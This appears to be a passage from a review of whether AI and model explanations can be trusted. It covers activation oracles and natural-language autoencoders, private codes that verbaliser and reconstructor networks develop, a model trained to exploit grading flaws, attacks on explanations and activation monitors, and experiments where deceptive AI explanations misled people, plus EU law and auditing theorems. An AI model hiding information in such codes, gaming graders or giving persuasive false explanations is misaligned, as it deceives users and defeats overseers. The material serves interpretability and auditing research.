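An unreliable oracle would be more useful with a trustworthy measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five confidence measures on the secret-word task, using four oracles, 20 possible words and 6,000 samples per oracle and measure. The table gives the range across the oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

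| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correct answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer given | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" confidence | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
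| A number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence score an oracle writes is not a reliable guide to whether its answer is right. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right 22 per cent of the time. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was, on average, more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

Scoring the 20 candidate words worked best because most of the wrong free-text answers were words outside the list, such as "secret", "password" or "yes". On those samples, scoring still found the right word in a third to a half of cases, so the oracles had extracted information that their free-text answers didn't contain.

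An auditor of the bank's model could use this method, since the plausible reasons for a refusal make a short list. But the method always returns something from the list, so its answer would be wrong if the right reason were missing. An auditor looking for a hidden objective usually has no list. Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling in that case, and checking the most confident answers by hand. They also report that Jakkli and colleagues, who tried released oracles on safety tasks in 2026, found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check.

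### Training a writer and a reader together

Researchers can train oracles only where they know the answers. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, avoid this limit. A verbaliser V turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor R turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Both start as copies of the explained model, and training minimises the average of

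‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learns at the same time from the verbaliser's latest descriptions.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early runs, the text sometimes became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both networks on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they told to imagine what a language model would be thinking about while reading a given passage. They also penalise the verbaliser for moving far from that starting point. The explanations therefore sound like plausible accounts of a model's thoughts from the outset, which is another reason not to judge them by their plausibility.

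Reconstruction quality is the share of the variation in activations that survives conversion to text and back. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. To see whether the explanations also became more informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests with known answers and applied them to three Claude models. Scores rose during training, though some only slightly. On a classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6's explanations rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that saw the original text would do well on all five tests, so the tests can measure progress but can't show that the explanations contain anything the original text doesn't.

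The case studies give better evidence of that. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training data into English but not the answers, and they then found such data. In another case, the explanation suggested that the model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

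### Could the explanation be a private code?

L2X's two networks learned a shared code because they were trained on the same objective. A verbaliser and its reconstructor are also trained on a shared objective, so they could do the same. The verbaliser could write "debt" whenever an activation encoded a bad postcode, and the reconstructor could learn to turn "debt" back into that activation. The explanation would then be false even though the reconstruction was excellent.

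Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction from the altered explanations was only slightly worse than from the originals, and the gap did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code in the choice or order of words. But a code that uses "debt" to mean "postcode" could survive all three changes, because none of them removes the false claim.

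*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaces one claim in an explanation with a false or different one and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If it gets clearly worse, the reconstructor was relying on the original claim. If the original claim is also false of the text, it may belong to a code. Dingeto then repeats the measurement with a second reconstructor that has never seen the verbaliser's output. A claim that helps only the first reconstructor is part of a convention between that reconstructor and the verbaliser.

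In small models trained on stories and marketplace scenes with known contents, codes appeared in all five standard runs, even though training began with correct descriptions. The share of claims the reconstructor relied on exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points. In one run, the code used a detail that came later in the text than the point where the activation was recorded, so the activation could not have contained it. With the independent reconstructor, reliance on the coded claims fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while reliance on true claims held up.

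A released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B produced reconstructions that scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but Dingeto could detect the reconstructor relying on only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims in the text. That figure is a lower bound, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing the text left the reconstruction intact, but hiding its content words ruined it. The reconstructor seems to use the text's general meaning, so wrong names and numbers hardly affect the score.

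Dingeto's remedy is to train the explained model as well. Small linear classifiers attached to its activations predict chosen facts, such as which words appear in the text, and training rewards the model for keeping those facts easy to read. In the artificial setting, new verbalisers then described the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6 to 44 per cent, so most were still false. Applying the method to a finished model requires further training, and the effect fades within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning if the classifiers are removed.

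### How much of the text is false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and stayed roughly as common throughout training. Claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than claims about its details. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records correctly named the subject but cited a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether a single claim was false.

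In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split explanations from four released autoencoders into claims and check every claim against the source text. Depending on the autoencoder, 76 to 93 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted. One source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave three wrong names. Explanations that are mostly false when read literally can evidently still carry a lot of information, because a judge who saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

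The percentages probably overstate the error somewhat. The rabbit in the couplet was a plan and had not yet appeared in the text the model had read, so a check against that text could count a mention of it as unsupported.

When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported content increased by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed flat. The two groups used different models and judges, so each result could be right for the models studied. Lek and colleagues also cite Zhang and Turner, who found that autoencoders with different starting points reached similar reconstruction scores although some gave much less plausible explanations, so users can't decide which autoencoder to believe from the score alone.

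Part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to make a single guess. Suppose an activation points left, right, up or down with equal probability, and the verbaliser correctly describes it as "horizontal". That rules out half the possibilities, but the best single guess is the average of left and right, which is still zero, so the guess doesn't improve and the verbaliser gets no reward. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. If the noisy copy could be either "up" or "right", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose "right".

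| Explained model | Unsupported claims, released version | Same recipe, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations stayed about as informative, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Neither the old reward nor the new one checks claims against the text.

### Recovering the text before answering

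*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents AVPO, which separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. One network reconstructs the source text from a single activation without seeing any question. A second language model then answers questions using only the reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, an auditor can at least check whether the mistake was already in the reconstructed text.

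The first network initially learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. It then writes several versions of each text, and further training favours the better ones. The score for a version is

0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × names and numbers

where the first two terms measure whether a model can answer questions from it, and the third measures how well its names and numbers match the original's. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the overall share of questions answered correctly from 39 to 62 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for an activation oracle and 49 per cent for the best rival. The same language model supplied the training scores and judged the final answers, which may flatter AVPO.

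Zhao and colleagues used a different judge when they tested on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text that was not in the training data. LatentQA and UAV are other verbalisers that answer questions directly.

| Method | Invented a patient's name | Correct name | Correct sex | Correct clinical finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| LatentQA | 90% | 9% | 100% | 2% |
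| UAV | 87% | 8% | 100% | 4% |
| AVPO, first stage of training only | 6% | 0% | 96% | 11% |
| AVPO, fully trained | 10% | 3% | 70% | 12% |
| Answering with no information | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

AVPO invents far fewer names, though it rarely gets the right one. This improvement appeared before the second stage of training, so it probably comes from separating reading from answering. The second stage made AVPO lose the patient's sex entirely, as accuracy afterwards was 70 per cent, the same as the answering model scores with no information. With a small decoder, over a third of the fully trained network's reconstructions of Llama activations were heavily repetitive, up from under 2 per cent.

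AVPO is also trained for a more modest task than the other verbalisers, which is to recover the model's input text. An auditor often has that text already. AVPO isn't trained to report information that is absent from the text, such as a secret word the model learned in training or a plan to rhyme with "rabbit".

### Deliberate manipulation

All the verbaliser error rates above come from systems that nobody was trying to corrupt. Much less is known about what an attacker could do. The clearest experiment is the one-token attack on sparse autoencoders. Something similar might work on a verbaliser, which is also a network that reads activations. Research has also shown that monitors that read activations can be evaded.

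A dishonest owner may not need an attack, because the owner can choose how to word a question, which layer to explain and which output to report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalisers into oracles and found that rewording a question shifted test scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. They also applied an autoencoder to a model trained to exploit known flaws in its grading system, and the explanations mentioned those flaws. Explanations from an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned some of the resulting habits but never their cause. Verbalisers also produce a different text on each run, so an owner could keep the most flattering one, just as a bank can rerun LIME.

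Dingeto tested a more direct attack, in which the attacker edits a finished explanation by replacing a true word with whichever false word gives the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87 per cent of the score penalty that a false word normally causes, so a user who relied on the score would have had little warning.

A probe on the activation did better, because editing the text can't change the activation. The probe ranked true claims above false ones 95 per cent of the time on the version of Pythia-160M trained to keep chosen words readable, compared with 51 per cent on the ordinary version. An attacker who knew the probe could lower the 95 per cent only to 91 per cent. But the training did not help with words outside the chosen set, so someone has to decide before training which facts will matter. The probe also detects only what an activation stores. If it detected the applicant's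 postcode, the auditor would still have to change the postcode and run the model again to learn whether the postcode had affected the decision.

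## Do false explanations change what people decide?

Most of the attacks described so far count as successful if they change the explanation, whether or not the new explanation would fool anyone. Experiments with human readers are much rarer. Baniecki and Biecek's 2023 list of the ten most common attacks on explanations includes one aimed directly at people's trust, for which they cite a single paper.

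### Law students and a biased bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a released defendant would flee or reoffend. All the students ruled out race and gender. They most wanted the model to use earlier spells in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

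Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite on both counts, along with three rule-based surrogates that closely matched its decisions. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the surrogates and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender shown? | Wanted features shown? | Agreement with the model | Would trust it |
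|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students per row, one changed answer moves a percentage by roughly ten points. The difference between 70 and 88 per cent could easily be chance, but the jump from 10 to 70 is too big for that. In their written reasons, the students also mostly cited whether race and gender appeared.

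The students couldn't have learned from the second or third surrogate that the model used race, so they weren't being careless. The instructions warned all of them that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes. This warning wasn't enough, and because everyone received it, the experiment can't show whether it helped a little.

### The verdict or the reasons?

When a false explanation comes with a false verdict, people may believe the verdict and ignore the explanation. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) showed crowd workers film reviews that a classifier had labelled positive or negative, with the words that supported the label highlighted. For some reviews, they reversed the label and highlighted words that supported the reversed one. They excluded workers who spent under five seconds per question or always gave the same answer, which left 140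 people and 3,500 answers.

On a five-point scale, average agreement that the label was correct was 3.74 for the honest versions and 3.58 for the reversed ones, a statistically significant (p = 0.008) but tiny difference. The deception appears to have worked nearly always, perhaps mainly because the paid crowd workers did not read closely. The full review was on the screen, so anyone who read it could usually have spotted a reversed label. No group saw reversed labels without highlighting, so the effect of the explanation itself is unknown.

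*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) included that comparison. Its 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

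A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a false reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the reported reductions in belief were 1.72 points from the verdict alone and a further 0.72 from the false reason. In both cases, the verdict alone accounts for about 70 per cent of the total change.

The title's claim that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones has weaker support. It comes from an analysis that Danry and colleagues had not planned in advance, and it is based on how far ratings moved. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point but down by three, so a false explanation can shift the rating further. The trivia half of the study also needs some caution, because one of its examples labels an explanation as deceptive for saying that an aircraft's black box is painted bright orange,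 which is true.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, used Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model than GPT-3, to write explanations for multiple-choice exam questions. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 questions, each with an answer and an explanation from the AI system. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for the rating.

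The explanations varied in four ways: the kind of reasoning, the kind of evidence, the tone and the layout. For a question q and a framing s, meaning one combination of the four, Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap as

ΔT(q, s) = mean trust(wrong answer, framing s) − mean trust(right answer, ordinary explanation)

where each mean is taken over participants. A positive gap means that people trusted the wrong answer more than the right one. Fan and colleagues also name a trust-retention ratio but give no formula for it. The obvious one is

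R = mean trust(wrong answers) / mean trust(right answers)

Their main finding is that people trusted both almost equally, with means of 4.53 and 4.59. But these means cover only the roughly 65 per cent of ratings where participants said the explanation was their main reason. Across all ratings, the means work out at about 4.43 and 4.81, which widens the gap from 0.06 to 0.38. Trust did fall when the answer was wrong, though not by much.

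Looking only at explanation-based ratings also excludes some participants who noticed a problem, because someone who recognises a wrong answer may well attribute their rating to their own knowledge. Among ratings based on prior knowledge, the means were 4.47 and 5.76, a gap of −1.29.

The averages conceal large differences between questions:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap | Ratio |
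|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 | 0.98 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 | 1.04 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 | 1.11 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 | 1.07 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 | 0.79 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 | 0.78 |
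| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 | 0.74 |

People mostly noticed wrong answers to easy questions. On hard questions, and in business and medicine, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

The youngest participants and those without a bachelor's degree distinguished least between the two. The gap was −0.14 for people aged 18 to 24, which could be due to chance, and between −0.48 and −0.60 for the age groups from 25 to 64. It was −0.19 to −0.26 for people without a bachelor's degree and −0.51 to −0.59 for people with one. The age and education results may be largely the same finding, because 84 of the 205 participants were under 25 and some came from a university, so many of those without a degree were probably students.

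Fan and colleagues also list people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, but their figures don't really support this. When answers were wrong, trust fell by 1.17 points among people who began by strongly trusting AI, more than in any other initial-trust group. Their mean trust in wrong answers was 4.61, below the 4.80 of people who only somewhat trusted AI. The strongly trusting group supplied just 185 ratings, about five people's worth.

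### How much of this is due to the framing?

Fan and colleagues conclude that persuasive framing keeps trust high when the answer is wrong, but their main comparison can't establish this under either of the two descriptions they give of it. In one place they say the ordinary explanations had no framing strategy, which means the framing and the correctness of the answer changed together. In another they say right and wrong answers used the same template, which means the framing didn't change and the gap in trust measures only whether people can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

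If people can't judge hard exam questions and would give any fluent explanation about 4.7, the gap would be close to zero even if framing had no effect. Separating this possibility from a real effect of framing would require right answers with persuasive explanations and wrong answers with ordinary ones. The data may already contain a few of the latter, since one of the 126 possible framings uses the plain version of all four aspects.

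The most trusted explanations resembled those of an expert. In nearly every subject, explanations that cited sources or statistics earned more trust than those without outside evidence. A neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattery or sympathy.

The ranking of individual framings is much less reliable. Average gaps ran from +0.91 for the best combination to −3.51 for the worst, but 15 of the 20 combinations at the two extremes used equations or proofs, which appeared only with mathematics and logic questions. Participants gave 826 ratings to wrong answers in that subject, which is six or seven per combination if spread evenly over 126 combinations. Averages of so few ratings will produce some extreme values by chance.

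### From trust to decisions

Fan and colleagues measured trust rather than decisions. They define trust as willingness to rely on the answer, but their sample question asks how much the participant trusts the explanation, and participants don't choose an answer of their own. The mean rating also doesn't show how many people would have acted on the answer. A mean of 4.5 could come from half the participants giving a 7 and half a 2, in which case half would probably accept the answer, or from everyone giving a 4 or a 5, in which case perhaps nobody would accept it without checking. In all six subjects, ratings of wrong answers were more spread out than ratings of right ones, so right and wrong answers could have similar means but different numbers of people willing to act on them.

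*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) comes closer to measuring decisions, because its participants could earn money for accuracy. When the models argued for wrong answers, participants' accuracy was lower than a control group's by 15.1 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 17.5 with DeepSeek v3. The arguments substantially affected what people chose, but the experiment tested persuasion in general, not explanations of a model's output.

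None of these experiments measured the decision facing the bank's applicant, who reads a misleading letter and has to decide whether to contest the refusal. The closest is the bail study, where the law students were in roughly the position of a regulator approving the bank's model, but the decision to deploy was hypothetical.

### What helps people resist

There is little evidence on the effect of warnings. Everyone in the bail study was warned, so there was no unwarned group to compare them with. *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (2024) lists several kinds of warning as future work, and its experiments used a second language model in place of a human user.

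Letting people ask their own questions looks more promising. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six students left over from the main study a tool that could show how the bail model treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six then trusted the model. Six is a very small sample. The bank would also have to offer such a tool and run it honestly.

Danry and colleagues gave participants a short test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind. High scorers were not significantly better at resisting false verdicts, whether or not the verdicts came with reasons. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a false explanation, and Danry and colleagues suggest this was due to overconfidence. This result seems to conflict with the large drop in trust that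 Fan and colleagues found when people relied on prior knowledge, but thinking that you know a topic is different from knowing the answer to a particular question.

Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when their logic was invalid, meaning that they would not have established the verdict even if true. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but they didn't test whether this helps. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and others in which phrasing explanations as questions improved people's judgement of whether a claim followed logically, but a dishonest provider would have no reason to phrase its explanations that way.

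Showing people the opposing case has had mixed results. Fan and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which debates between two language models helped people find errors, even on subjects outside their expertise. But the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people made more mistakes about rumours and headlines when they also saw generated statements for and against each one.

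False claims can also be corrected afterwards. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Participants it had deceived were then told so and had a second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims. This was possible because the researchers knew exactly whom they had misled and about what.

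Fan and colleagues propose software that would look up every figure and citation in an explanation, mark each as verified or unverifiable, and perhaps block explanations that failed. They have not tested this, and one of their own examples shows how hard it could be. The explanation cites a real physiology textbook to support the answer that the epiglottis moves upward to keep food out of the airway, when it actually folds down. A check that only confirmed the book's existence would mark the citation as verified. Looking things up would not help with a refusal letter, because no published source records how many points the applicant lost for her debt.

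## Can outsiders check the explanations they are given?

The refused applicant can at least demand reasons under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court considered what this means in practice in the case of an Austrian woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

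The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that the company told CK it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court handling her case, the information she received pointed to a very good rating, while her actual score implied that she couldn't afford €10 a month. The court's expert wanted the company to disclose its formula and CK's values. The expert also wanted it to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the formula and values.

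On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how (press summary, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

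The AI Act adds a second right, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. People significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, as *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the leasing industry federation Leaseurope, notes. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law grants the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, takes this to mean that the GDPR right comes first. Article 86 would then matter most where a human makes the final decision.

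The AI Act generally applied from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act without postponing Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. A private bank's system already in use by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Article 86 may therefore have little effect on banks before the end of 2027.

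Neither right gives the applicant a way to tell whether the reasons she receives are true.

### Why one explanation proves nothing

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the bank to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for the colour of their skin and gives a different reason. To make lying as hard as possible, they require every explanation to be a rule that fits the person and leads to the decision that person received, so the bank couldn't blame high debt when refusing someone who has none.

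The bank can still lie about any single decision. It decides with f, finds a second rule that ignores the postcode but gives this applicant the same result, and explains the second rule instead. Such rules are easy to find, because exactly half of all the rules that ignore postcodes give her the same result as f. Each rule that approves her can be paired with one that refuses her by reversing all its outputs.

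With a decision tree, the bank only has to remove each test of the postcode and keep the branch that the applicant took. Suppose it used this tree instead of its formula:

- if the postcode's default rate is above 6 per cent, refuse anyone whose debt exceeds 35 per cent of income
- otherwise, refuse anyone whose debt exceeds 50 per cent of income

The applicant has a debt of 40 per cent and lives in an 8 per cent postcode. In her letter, the bank would say that it refuses people whose debt exceeds 35 per cent. It would tell someone with the same debt in a better postcode that it approves people whose debt is no more than 50 per cent. Each letter is convincing on its own, and the two people would notice the contradiction only if they compared them.

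Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an incoherent pair if they match on every permitted feature but receive different decisions. They prove that a model has such a pair exactly when it uses a forbidden feature. If no pair exists, changing the forbidden features never changes a decision, so the model does not use them. Trying every possible input would therefore always catch a lie about using forbidden features, but most models have far too many possible inputs for that.

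The pair consists of two decisions, and the explanations add only the bank's claim about which features it used. An attribution such as "Debt −16" is a weaker claim than a rule. It does not imply that the bank refuses everyone with that debt, so an approved applicant with the same debt would not contradict it.

### How many pairs it takes

Le Merrer and Trédan measured how rare incoherent pairs are in the German credit data, which describe 1,000 bank customers by 24 features. They trained 30 small neural networks and treated four features as forbidden. For each of 50 customers held back from training, they replaced the forbidden values with those of the other 49 customers in turn and counted how often the decision changed.

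| Feature replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs for a 99% chance of a contradiction | Pairs for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The paper lists the numbers in the last column as those required for 99 per cent confidence, but they match 99.9 per cent. It also seems to have swapped the numbers for employment and age. The numbers in the 99 per cent column follow from the measured rates.

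These rates are averages over 30 networks, and the networks differed a lot. For sex and marital status, the standard deviation was 0.51 percentage points, almost twice the average, so some networks would have needed many more pairs. A tester also doesn't know the rate in advance, and finding no contradictions can't prove there are none.

Changing one forbidden feature to a random value worked better, altering 8.09 per cent of decisions. At that rate, testing 55 pairs would give a 99 per cent chance of finding a contradiction. But the profiles looked artificial, which a provider might notice. A provider can also limit how many queries each user makes.

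Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that their results undermine the whole idea of explaining remote decisions. That seems too strong for this dataset, because a consumer organisation might be able to collect 200 pairs even though one applicant can't. Heavy discrimination is also easier to find. If a bank approves 60 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of another, and the two groups match on everything else, at least 12 per cent of matched pairs must receive different decisions, so 37 pairs are enough for a 99 per cent chance of finding one.

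### Turning a letter into a testable claim

An incoherent pair shows that the bank used a forbidden feature, but not how well its letters describe the model in general. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who wants to measure that. The auditor could be a regulator, or a group of customers who pool their letters. The auditor has a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the explanation for each, but can't make up cases or look inside the model.

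Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation of the decision on x as a pair (Rₓ, hₓ), where Rₓ is a region of inputs that contains x and hₓ is a simple classifier meant to agree with f inside that region. Anchors, which explains decisions with if-then rules, fits this definition directly because its region is a box, such as "debt above 35 per cent and income below 36", and hₓ gives the same decision everywhere in the box. Gradient methods and LIME fit less directly because they imply a linear approximation near x without stating how far it extends.

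Three quantities follow, where x and x′ are random cases from the data:

local loss at x = Pr[hₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in Rₓ]

explainability loss = Pr[local loss at x ≥ γ]

locality λ = the smallest value, over all x, of Pr[x′ is in Rₓ]

Suppose a letter says that the bank refuses everyone in the box above, and the box covers 5 per cent of applicants. A pool of 1,000 letters will include about 50 people from the box. If the bank approved 10 of them, the local loss is about 20 per cent. An auditor who set the threshold γ at 10 per cent would count this explanation as bad. The explainability loss is the share of all letters whose local loss exceeds the threshold. A plain average of the local losses could be the same for a few terrible explanations as for many mediocre ones.

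A smaller region makes a low loss easier to achieve. If the region contains only the applicant, the explanation is automatically correct but gives no information beyond the decision itself. A region that contains everyone requires hₓ to replace the whole model.

### How the data requirement grows

The auditor can split the sample in two and use the cases in one half to test the explanations in the other. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove in their Theorem 4.2 that this works with a number of cases that, leaving out constants and logarithms, is at most

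1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

Here ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share of bad explanations, and ε₁ allows the auditor to misjudge explanations whose local loss is close to the threshold. With γ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 0.05, the formula gives 8,400 cases if every region covers at least 5 per cent of the data. The number rises to about 400 million if the smallest region covers one person in a million.

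Theorem 4.1 shows that no cleverer method can avoid this growth in the worst case. For any auditing method, almost any data distribution and any sufficiently small locality λ, there are a model and an explainer that defeat the method. Its estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 whenever the number of cases is no more than

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48 and γ to be below 1/3. For small tolerances, the data needed therefore grow roughly as 1/λ, as in the upper bound.

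The hardest part of the proof is showing that an auditor with only two or three cases per region, too few to judge any one explanation, can't succeed by combining the evidence from thousands of explanations. To show this, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg draw f at random from a family of models built so that seeing fewer than about 1/ε cases in a region reveals nothing about which model it is. About half the explanations are bad in some of these models, and the share is 4ε₂ higher in others, so no single estimate can be within ε₂ of both. With probability at least 5/6, the data leave each possibility with a probability of at least 2/5. The auditor's chance of error is therefore at least 5/6 × 2/5 = 1/3, whatever the answer.

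The exponent is slightly below 1 because several cases can land in one tiny region by chance before the sample reaches 1/λ, just as two people in a small group can share a birthday.

### An example in 20 dimensions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg work out how small the regions of an accurate explanation are for an artificial dataset in d dimensions. A case is equally likely to lie on any of three spheres with the same centre and slightly different radii. The model outputs "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. The explainer must use a ball as its region and a simple classifier with a straight boundary.

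A large ball around a point on the outer sphere takes in parts of all three spheres, and because they curve, no straight boundary can separate the "no" cases from the "yes" cases on both sides. A ball small enough to avoid this problem contains hardly any data, because in high dimensions only a tiny part of a sphere's surface lies close to a given point. Either the local loss is at least 1/6, or the region covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data (Theorem 5.1).

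| Dimensions | Largest share an accurate explanation can cover | Random cases expected before one falls in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 27 | At least 27 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | At least 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,162,261,467 | At least 1.2 billion |

In 20 dimensions, finding a single useful case already means checking more cases than there are people in the EU, and one case would not be enough to estimate the loss.

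The figure of 1.2 billion applies to an auditor who waits for cases to fall in one particular region. The general lower bound is much weaker at this scale. With both tolerances at 0.01 and λ at 3^(−19), the constants in the proof of Theorem 4.1 rule out a reliable audit only up to about 84,000 cases. The hardest models could require far more, but the proof doesn't establish that.

A model with more features isn't necessarily harder to explain either. If the bank's formula had 20 features instead of four, it would still be linear, so one region could cover every applicant and one simple classifier could match every decision. The three spheres are hard to explain because the answer changes twice over a short distance and the boundaries curve.

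Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect real image classifiers to be as bad as their example, because the pixels highlighted in a photograph of a dog are so specific to that photograph that the implied linear rule would hardly work on another. This argument is plausible, but it isn't backed by a measurement of locality. They consider Anchors both useful and auditable for tables with few features.

### What the theorems leave out

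The lower bound concerns the hardest models, but an auditor who knows something about the model may need far less data. If the bank said that its model was a weighted sum of four features plus a constant, and gave applicants their exact scores, five typical applicants could together work out the constant and all four weights. A sixth could test whether the model really had that form.

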